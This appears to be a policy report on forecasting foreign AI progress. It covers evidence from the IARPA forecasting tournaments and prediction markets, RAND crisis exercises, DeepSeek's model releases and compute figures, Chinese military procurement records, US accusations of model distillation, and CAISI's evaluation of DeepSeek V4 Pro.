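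For a network on foreign AI, 86 percent might be reasonable if a chip specialist, a linguist, a cyber specialist and a test engineer each answered from separate evidence. If the four had spent a week drafting on a shared page, 77 percent would be safer. Pooling can't correct an error that everyone shares. The agencies on the atomic committee all relied on the same low figures for Soviet uranium, and extremising their views would have made a wrong date look more certain.

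### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a forecasting competition between five university teams. Each team could recruit any forecasters and combine their forecasts by any method. The intelligence community chose the questions, which covered subjects such as oil prices, leadership changes and clashes between China and Japan. Thousands of forecasters made more than a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*.

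The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Its forecasters were volunteers from the public with at least a bachelor's degree. About three-quarters were American, 83 percent were men, and their average age was 36. The project had 2,246 forecasters at the start of the first year and 1,648 at the start of the second. Over the two years they answered 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average, and they could change their answers at any time. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

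The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average the available estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the project put the top 2 percent, 60 people it called superforecasters, in five teams of 12.

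Mellers and colleagues report these average Brier scores for the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

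Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as people working alone were in its last week. This is the most useful result for anyone who has to warn early. Teams helped more than training did, but training took very little effort for what it achieved.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the project's advantage. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training, and working in teams or markets each accounted for about 10 percent. The pooling formula, which extremised the log-odds, added 35 percent over a simple average. Its best formula was 60 percent more accurate than the plain average of untrained people working alone, and 40 percent more accurate than the other universities' teams. A 2023 review by Mellers and colleagues attributes over half of the improvement from training, teams and selection to a reduction in noise,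 meaning random scatter in people's judgements, rather than to the removal of bias.

Random assignment makes the results on training and teams strong evidence of cause and effect. Some "untrained" people in the second year had taken a different course in the first, but that would make training look less effective than it was. The evidence on superforecasters is less clear. They kept their lead in the second year, so it wasn't luck. But the project did not leave half of its top performers in ordinary teams for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the second-year result came from talent rather than good colleagues, a flattering title and hard work. Superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and an analyst with a full-time job at another agency may not be able to update forecasts that often.

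The scoring also rewarded forecasters for exaggerating. IARPA averaged each forecaster's daily scores over the days a question stayed open, and a question closed early if the event happened. A bold early forecast therefore counted heavily when it was right, but was diluted by many later days when it was wrong. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the Good Judgment Project would have won anyway, because its superforecasters were between 35 and 72 percent more accurate than any other team, a larger margin than the 10 or 20 percent the flaw might have given it. But the 35 percent credited to the pooling formula may be too high, because extremising makes forecasts bolder, which the scoring rewarded. Questions such as "Will a Chinese model reach this score by July?" have the same problem. A network can avoid it by scoring every question up to its original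 deadline, with a perfect score for each day after the event.

### The classified prediction market

In 2010 IARPA and an ODNI office opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Traders used points to buy and sell contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 0.60 represented a 60 percent chance. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the prediction market with the agencies' ordinary analysis. They took 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, each a consensus of leading analysts from several agencies, and turned their forecasts into 99 questions for the market. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability each report seemed to imply. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with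 the market's price on the same day. With outcomes scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the market was off by 0.302 on average and the reports by 0.416.

Traders could use news that came out after the reports, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days later. But the market's lead shrank with longer delays, from 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days, when it should have grown if news explained it. The readers also made a second estimate of what each report implied in light of current events, which reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

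A more serious problem is that the study measured the reports through their readers. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, people who had read the same report inferred probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart. The readers had also given their own opinion just beforehand, and their interpretations correlated with it (0.52). Measured by squared error, the readers' own forecasts were not significantly worse than the market's, although they had worked alone and without trading. The study is therefore weak evidence that crowds beat experts, and better evidence that information is lost between writer and reader when a report gives no numbers. A network could fix this by printing the numbers.

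Neither method was well calibrated, because events happened less often than the probabilities implied. When the market's price was around 70 percent, 4 of 15 events happened. When the reports gave a similar probability, 8 of 24 did. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered "no chance" every time would have had an average error of about 0.18, lower than either method's. That forecaster would still have been useless, because the purpose of the reports was to warn about those 18 events.

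Another comparison was between the intelligence analysts' classified prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's public volunteers. Press reports that superforecasters beat analysts by 30 percent are based on it, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, calls this a misconception. The 30 percent gap was between the project's best pooling formula and the classified market, and part of it came from the formula. When the volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. Access to classified information therefore seems to have given the analysts little advantage on those questions, although the two groups differed in other ways.

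A small network would probably do better to poll its members than to open a market. Markets need enough traders, and the classified one seems to have had too little trading. If a network wants a market, it should have a program take the other side of every trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets run this way were more accurate than those where participants traded directly with each other. The program sets the price of a "yes" contract at e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far. A larger b makes each trade move the price less.

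### Why officials did not use the forecasts

By one estimate, analysts cited the prediction market in only 10 to 20 finished assessments in ten years. The National Intelligence Council ran the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders thought a research agency should not run a finished system. Funding ended in 2020. Tournament-style polls did even worse. Nobody interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) knew of an attempt to use them in a finished report.

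Samotin and her co-authors asked 25 officials and analysts how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any career reward for citing a crowd forecast. Fifty-six percent pointed to a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent thought the tools were hard to use or understand. The interviewees all knew the projects and many had links to them, so they may have been more inclined to blame the bureaucracy than the product. Still, a network that spent its first year building a better website would be neglecting the larger obstacles.

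The lack of interest is understandable, because an official can't tell from a bare number what to do. Stastny and Lehner found a sign that the written analysis was useful even where its forecasts were not. In 37 cases a reader moved their estimate away from the report's forecast, and 32 of those changes made the estimate more accurate. One reader went from 60 percent to 25 percent after reading a report that seemed to imply 75 percent. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned from the explanation of causes, and they suggest using crowds to forecast events and written analysis to explain them.

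A short page on the four analysts' forecasts could give the pooled 77 percent, the range from 60 to 90 percent, and the reason for the spread. For example, the analyst at 60 percent may doubt that the laboratory has enough chips. The official then knows that news about chips would change the forecast and can ask collectors for it.

The page should also state how often the network's earlier forecasts at that level came true. Few official products could do this, because the agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reject the common defence that such checks would be impossible or unwise. Analysts worry that managers will punish them for one unlucky forecast, but a network could reduce this worry by publishing only the pooled forecast's score and giving members their own scores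 in private.

### Writing AI questions that can be settled

Nobody could score answers to the question "Will China catch up with the United States in AI by 2028?", though it is a natural one for an official to ask. Stastny and Lehner show how to make such a question usable. One of their invented reports contains a warning of "widespread internal violence" in a country. The market question was whether, before a given date, two named groups would have a clash that killed at least 100 people within a week, including at least 10 on each side. A note explained who counted as a member of each group, defined "before" to the second, and listed the news sources that would be used to decide the outcome.

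An AI question needs the same treatment, and the details are more technical. A workable version might ask whether a developer based in mainland China will release, before 1 July 2027, a model that scores at least 70 percent on a named version of a named benchmark when CAISI tests it. A held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public, is preferable because the developer is unlikely to have trained on it. The note would then have to cover:

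- how many attempts the model gets at each task, which tools it may use and how much the tester may spend, since each of these can move a score by several points;
- whether a Chinese company's adapted version of someone else's open-weight model counts;
- how long after the deadline the tester has to publish, so that a slow test of a June release doesn't turn a "yes" into a "no";
- who decides if CAISI never tests the model, or if the benchmark's owner withdraws it.

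Asking members about several scores and several dates at once shows how fast they expect progress to be. It also exposes mistakes, such as giving a higher probability to a score of at least 80 percent than to a score of at least 70 percent by the same date.

Precise wording can favor events that are easy to settle over the ones an official cares about. A benchmark score, for example, is a poor substitute for knowing whether a model would help an army. Precision also may not improve accuracy. Stastny and Lehner left 28 of their questions vague, and the market's average error was 0.300 on those and 0.305 on the precise ones. The administrators were able to settle all 28 at their own discretion, but that discretion would probably cause more arguments on questions about AI, where companies and governments have a stake in the answer.

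### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked AI specialists and superforecasters how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists' median answer was 8.6 percent and the superforecasters' was 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 1.67 and 1.91, close to the worst possible score of 2. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

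Four questions about one technology are a small sample, and a single surprise in AI research could have made the forecasts on all four wrong. But the superforecasters' result is consistent with their habit of starting from past frequencies. That habit works well in geopolitics, where most of the dramatic events people ask about don't happen. It can mislead in AI, where scores that stayed low for years have risen suddenly. A network should therefore give its specialists the 45-minute training and score them, rather than hand its AI questions to generalists, even those with a good record on coups and elections.

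Some forecasts have been too cautious, but others have not. The assumption that Chinese models stay six months behind, for example, was nearly right about Zhipu's cyber skills. Other forecasts can't be scored. In April 2025, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cited experts who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, could arrive within two or three years. People don't agree on how to test for AGI, so when that period ends they will still be able to argue about whether it has arrived.

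AI systems now make forecasts as well. Balakrishnan and her co-authors, writing for SCSP and the Alan Turing Institute, found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, which they blamed on patchy data and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders. But AI forecasting was already improving. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill, though the best human forecasters still ranked ahead of the AI systems. A network could add a model's forecast to its pool at almost no cost. It should not count three models as three independent opinions, though, since they will have learned from much the same public text.

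### The Two Moonshots exercise

An accurate probability is useful only if decision makers know what to do with it. RAND has been studying this with a series of exercises in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and do not prepare beforehand. A facilitator acts as National Security Advisor. The participants discuss options in two rounds and recommend a course of action to the president, while note-takers record what they say.

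The scenario closest to a network's work is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants first received intelligence reports of a Chinese Communist Party decision to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, they learned that a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

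Participants had been told about Chinese intent and money, but they wanted a judgement about capability. They asked whether anyone could reach AGI in 12 months and whether the American company's claim was true. They also wanted a quick way to find out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage or one that a rival could soon erase. They debated what was holding AI companies back, and often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified government data.

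Their recommendations depended on beliefs the intelligence had not settled. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about the technology's safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Their estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined "AGI".

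That last result is a strong argument for asking questions that can be settled. A network could have replaced "AGI within 12 months" with pooled forecasts, for example on whether the Chinese programme would have a certain number of chips running by the sixth month, or whether its models could do a stated share of an AI engineer's work by the twelfth. Participants would still have disagreed about policy, but with the same event in mind.

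Other scenarios produced similar requests. In Robot Insurgency, which involves a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, participants wanted fast technical analysis of AI models and doubted that the government could provide it without help from AI companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and collecting more intelligence among the proposals. According to RAND's Girven, the team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios by the time the Two Moonshots results came out. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

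The exercises are a good way to discover what officials would ask for, and SCSP's proposal would have benefited from a list of those requests. They can't show how likely any scenario is. They also can't show what real officials would do, because a participant who recommends confronting China in a two-hour exercise doesn't face the consequences. The scenario also shaped the discussion, since a group that hears about a 12-month race in the first few minutes will naturally talk about speed. Participants couldn't question the source of the reports or wait for better ones.

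The six runs also do not show whether better intelligence leads to better decisions, because every group received the same basic story. RAND could test this by giving the groups different reports. Half could read that the Chinese programme will "likely" miss its deadline, and the other half could read a pooled probability with the range of estimates and the reason they differ. If both halves made the same recommendations, a network would have less reason to spend its members' time refining the probability.

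## Evidence on Chinese AI from open sources and companies

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. By DeepSeek's account, R1 beat OpenAI's comparable o1 model on several benchmarks. Within days DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release had surprised them, although much of the evidence had been public for months.

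### What was public before R1

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Chinese media profiled the start-up in 2023, the year it was founded, and reported that it wanted to build AGI. They also knew that High-Flyer had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants.

In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and larger Chinese companies cut their prices in response. The savings came from new designs that DeepSeek had published, one of which reduced a model's memory use to 5–13 percent of the usual amount. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. These details come from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a newsletter translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang estimated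 that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best for the same result, because they were half as efficient in model design and training and half as efficient in their use of data. He said that bans on chip shipments were his problem and that money never had been.

In August 2024, DeepSeek described its computing cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, summarises the paper's finding that the cluster reached nearly 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's system at 60 percent of the cost.

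The clearest warning came in November, when DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online only about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's own figures, which show the R1 preview solving 52.5 percent of the problems on a hard school mathematics test, against 44.6 percent for o1-preview. DeepSeek also promised to publish the weights.

Specialists noticed DeepSeek. ChinaTalk called it "the Chinese AI lab to watch", and a Bloomberg columnist had written about one of its coding models in mid-2024, as Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* recalls. DeepSeek's preview also changed the minds of people who did not follow China closely. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* came from someone who had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind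 and now did not know what to think.

### Why officials were surprised

Nobody outside DeepSeek could see how many chips the company had, what it had spent on failed experiments or where all its training data came from. DeepSeek had also reported the November scores itself, so a cautious analyst might have waited for the weights.

Other evidence existed but does not seem to have reached the people who needed it. Anyone could use the preview through a chatbot, so a government engineer could have begun testing it that day. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly been using DeepSeek's chatbot since the autumn. The Cipher Brief's article attributes this partly to the agencies' priorities, since most of their collectors and analysts still worked on traditional threats. It also cites their rules, which treated a conversation with an American technology company as foreign intelligence collection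 and required a lengthy review.

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told staff at the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in five months, according to OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan in The Washington Times (2025). Mulligan said that nobody had expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. OpenAI was well placed to judge how hard its method would be to reproduce, but less well placed to judge who in Hangzhou might do it. An analyst who had read DeepSeek's papers could have advised officials on the second question.

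The agencies may have given a warning. Their work on DeepSeek is secret, and The Cipher Brief's article infers that there was no adequate warning mainly from the officials' surprise, which an unread warning would also have produced. The signs were also less clear at the time than they look now, because China had seven prominent start-ups building large models and an analyst would have had to pick out the right one. But ChinaTalk did so from public material. Oliver Guest of the think tank IAPS makes a similar point about open sources in supporting the AI Action Plan's instruction to monitor foreign frontier projects. For R1, a few people reading Chinese papers and testing new models, with a quick route to senior officials, would probably have helped more than new secret sources.

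### Reading technical reports

A month before R1, DeepSeek released the model V3 and explained its training in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), for a total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Altogether, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

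An engineer can check some of what companies report. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for less than two months, for a total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. Dividing the hours by the number of chips gives about 54 days. The figures are therefore consistent, which is reassuring but doesn't prove they are true.

DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* cites Gregory Allen of CSIS, who thought the full cost could be much higher, and unnamed experts who told Reuters that the investment in chips for earlier stages could have exceeded $1 billion. The cost of the final run measures efficiency, but an official who wants to know which other companies could do the same needs the cost of the whole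 programme.

Technical reports can mislead even when every number in them is right, because the developer decides what to include. DeepSeek's stated exclusions, for example, cover experiments on data but do not mention the cost of acquiring the data, an omission that became important in 2026. FASAC's panels had the same difficulty with Soviet papers.

### Estimating compute

To estimate a country's compute, analysts add up the chips it makes and imports, then multiply the total by the speed of each chip and the share of time it does useful work. Errors in these figures also multiply. If the chip count, the speed and the share in use could each be 30 percent too low or too high, the estimate could be anywhere from about a third of the true figure to more than twice as much.

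China's AI chips are hard to count because some buyers hide their purchases. IAPS's Peter Wildeford, citing the Financial Times, wrote that over $1 billion worth of AI chips were smuggled into China while the White House was writing its 2025 Action Plan. Sales records can also point to the wrong country. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China asked Nvidia how its restricted chips had come to power DeepSeek's models. According to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, Nvidia answered that its Singapore revenue reflects customers' billing addresses and that the chips are shipped elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan, but not to China. Analysts could therefore badly overestimate China's supply if they treated Singapore's purchases as disguised Chinese imports, but could miss real smuggling if they ignored those purchases.

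In June 2025 SCSP and the intelligence company Strider listed the addresses, operating status, capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres. One of them is about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan and runs assistants built on DeepSeek's models. Collectors can use such a list to decide where to look, but it is less useful for estimating what one developer can train, because several companies may rent space in the same building and some of the capacity may be idle.

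Analysts can also estimate the computing power and money used to train a finished model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did this for V3, using general formulas and DeepSeek's published figures for model size and training data. The formulas gave 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which the paper converted into about 2.5 million GPU-hours, implying that each chip sustained roughly 320 trillion operations a second. The GPU-hour estimate was about 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million. The estimated cost, $2.9 million, was about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because the paper assumed cheaper computing.

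This makes it unlikely that V3's low cost came from a secret way around the usual relationship between compute and model size. But both numbers depend on DeepSeek's description of its own model, so an analyst can't use the estimate to detect a false description. The error would also be much larger for an unreleased model, because the analyst would have to guess its size and training data.

Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek owns differ far more. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed in 2024 that it had at least 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. A Chinese commentary in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* rejected that number and said public information pointed to 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s. NSDPI also called the reports of 50,000 unsubstantiated.

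Running continuously, 3,000 H800s would provide about 26 million GPU-hours a year, enough to train V3 nine times. With 50,000, DeepSeek could train it more than 150 times. V3 is therefore compatible with either estimate. Officials would most like to know how many experiments DeepSeek could run and how soon it could train a much larger model, and both depend on which estimate is right.

### Reading military procurement records

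In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined generative AI in military intelligence by combining Chinese procurement records with patents, military newspapers, academic papers and contractors' own publicity.

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchasing records of the Chinese military and defence industry, most of them from late 2023 onward. Only three were likely purchases, or attempted purchases, for intelligence work. Another 15 were plausible but too vague to confirm. Chinese documents often use the term "large model", which covers more than generative AI. Haver counted these references only when other details indicated that they meant generative AI, which made the count lower but more reliable.

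The three likely cases are:

- an April 2025 notice from an unnamed military or defence industry body that wanted internet data collected and translated, and a large model to answer questions about it and write reports;
- a November 2024 tender for a system to spot early signs of infectious disease in online data, probably under the military's disease control centre;
- an August 2024 tender by a research institute of a state shipbuilder for tools to process scientific and technical intelligence.

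Specialists might classify some of these differently. Haver inferred that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology because the third tender asked for a tool that worked with an "OpenAI interface". A machine-learning engineer would be less sure, because many developers, including DeepSeek, offer access to their models through the format OpenAI introduced, so the phrase may describe only how programs exchange messages. A military analyst might also ask whether disease monitoring belongs under intelligence or medicine.

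The purchasing records are better evidence of how fast DeepSeek spread. By late May 2025 Haver had found more than 150 references to it, though one document could contain several. The earliest dated from February, soon after the release of R1, and DeepSeek appeared significantly more often than the models of Zhipu or Alibaba. Haver concluded that the military had very likely adopted DeepSeek quickly. The records do not show whether it used the models for intelligence. Haver relied for that on a contractor, TRS, which claimed to have supplied military customers with an intelligence model built on DeepSeek's, but warned that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

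A tender shows what a buyer wanted, but not whether the product worked or whether anyone used it. Counts of tenders can also be too low, because secret units may not advertise and soldiers can download open-weight models without buying anything. Patents have a similar weakness. A state arms institute obtained one in May 2025 for a military model trained on five kinds of intelligence, including reports from human sources, but a patent can describe a system that nobody has built. In June 2024, Chinese military researchers wrote that existing language models made up too much information to be used directly on open-source intelligence.

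Open sources may also become less trustworthy. Haver points out that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to fill them with convincing false material. A tender would be much easier to fake than a data centre, so analysts should look for a second sign of each important purchase, such as a contractor's accounts or a job advertisement.

### What American companies' logs can show

American developers have records of how other companies use their models, and this information would not appear in any Chinese document. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China.

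On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused those three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They named American models that individual developers had copied from and the skills each wanted. They said Moonshot, for instance, had used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained this way.

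The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is "the critical core" of how these companies develop models. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of the companies' effort than of their gains. Even 100 billion copied tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that V3 was trained on, so copied outputs could not have replaced most of its training data. But post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, and a small amount of excellent data can make a large difference at that stage. The claim could therefore hold for reasoning and coding skills but not for the rest of the model.

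The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But public release dates show that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged the records of several campaigns. Either way, the list doesn't reliably show which models DeepSeek used to train the original R1.

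### Beijing's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) translates the statement, which calls distillation a neutral technique used by companies everywhere. The ministry also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies. The state newspaper Global Times published a fuller text in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, in which the ministry added that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models.

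AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not establish what each company did, which only the companies can answer.

The ministry is right that Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest, since they would benefit from restrictions on the developers they accuse. That doesn't make their logs false, but it is a good reason for someone else to examine them. CAISI engineers could review a sample and report whether the pattern of requests looks more like someone collecting training data or ordinary heavy use. They would also need records from several companies, because each company sees only the requests to its own models.

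Public tests are less conclusive. A Chinese model that phrases its answers like Claude may have trained on Claude's outputs, or it may have learned the style from the large amount of AI-written text on the internet.

### The House report

The House report on Chinese open-weight models appeared on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), names two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, as the report's publishers. Their committees received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers.

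The report gives readers little independent confirmation of the distillation accusations. The House Homeland Security Committee lists the September advisory among its sources, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* attributes the central claim to federal investigations. If the agencies relied on the companies' logs and the committees relied on the agencies and the companies, the three accusations may rest on the same evidence. The British and American estimates of Soviet uranium agreed for a similar reason. The classified annex may contain separate evidence, which a cleared network could check.

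The committees also said that American data-labelling companies, which prepare training examples for AI developers, have been selling such data to Chinese companies. This data is a source of progress that doesn't involve copying from a model, and an analyst who attributed every improvement to distillation would miss it.

The report is more convincing on how American companies use Chinese models, because it draws on those companies' own submissions. Companies under investigation by Congress had little reason to exaggerate their use of these models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere built its main coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families.

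Total use is harder to establish. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the report's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August, 60 percent of tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this could drastically understate their use, since a company that runs a model on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's records. But the sample is also biased toward these models, because people who use such a service are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheap model, and many customers of American developers buy from them directly. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of open-weight models' share of the whole market.

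Uren finds the account of security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees say that ordinary evaluations may not detect some problems in Chinese models, but Uren thinks this is probably true of any AI system. He thinks the bigger danger is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough.

### What copying implies about a capability lag

A test such as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro can measure a capability lag but not explain it. A developer with its own methods may be six months behind because it has fewer chips, and it could catch up and take the lead if it gets more. A developer that mainly copies American models has to wait until it can use one, then collect its outputs and train on them. Its lag can shrink only to the time those steps take.

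The two explanations lead to different forecasts:

| What changes | If the developer mainly uses its own methods | If it mainly copies |
|---|---|---|
| American companies block distillation | Little effect on the lag | The lag grows |
| American companies keep their best models private | Little effect | The lag grows |
| American progress speeds up | The lag probably grows | The lag stays about the same |
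| The developer gets many more chips | The lag shrinks and could reverse | The lag shrinks a little |

American officials have mostly described the second case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that Chinese developers distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had written that such developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that their models only appear to match American ones. If he is right, benchmarks that cover the copied skills will understate the lag on other work.

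Bessent's "never" goes too far, because developers can copy and invent at the same time. The advisory warns that distillation reduces the need for compute and basic research, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. A company can spend what it saves on original work. DeepSeek's V2 designs are an example, since a model's answers do not reveal how its developer built it.

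Simple copying also does not easily explain Zhipu's cyber skills, because they matched those of Mythos Preview, which had never been generally released. Zhipu may have learned them from another American model, since the agencies say it extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. It may also have developed some itself.

The advisory suggested ways for American companies to detect and hinder distillation, which creates a chance to test whether copying matters. If it does and the companies follow the advice, a Chinese developer's lag should grow most in the skills it copied most, such as software engineering. A chip shortage would be more likely to slow its progress in all skills. A network could measure the lag in each skill now and again in six months, and compare the results. Until then, the network should give officials two forecasts, one for Chinese developers that keep their access to American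 models and one for those that lose it.

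## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model that by the company's figures was about as capable as the best American models of two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks and published the results on 1 May. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On six of the nine benchmarks, CAISI's scores would support DeepSeek's claim. The disagreement therefore comes from the other three benchmarks and from how CAISI converts scores into months of lag.

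### Running the model

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek therefore never saw the held-out tasks and could not alter the model during the test. However, a mistake in the set-up would lower the scores, and readers would blame the model. To guard against this, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the maximum amount of reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

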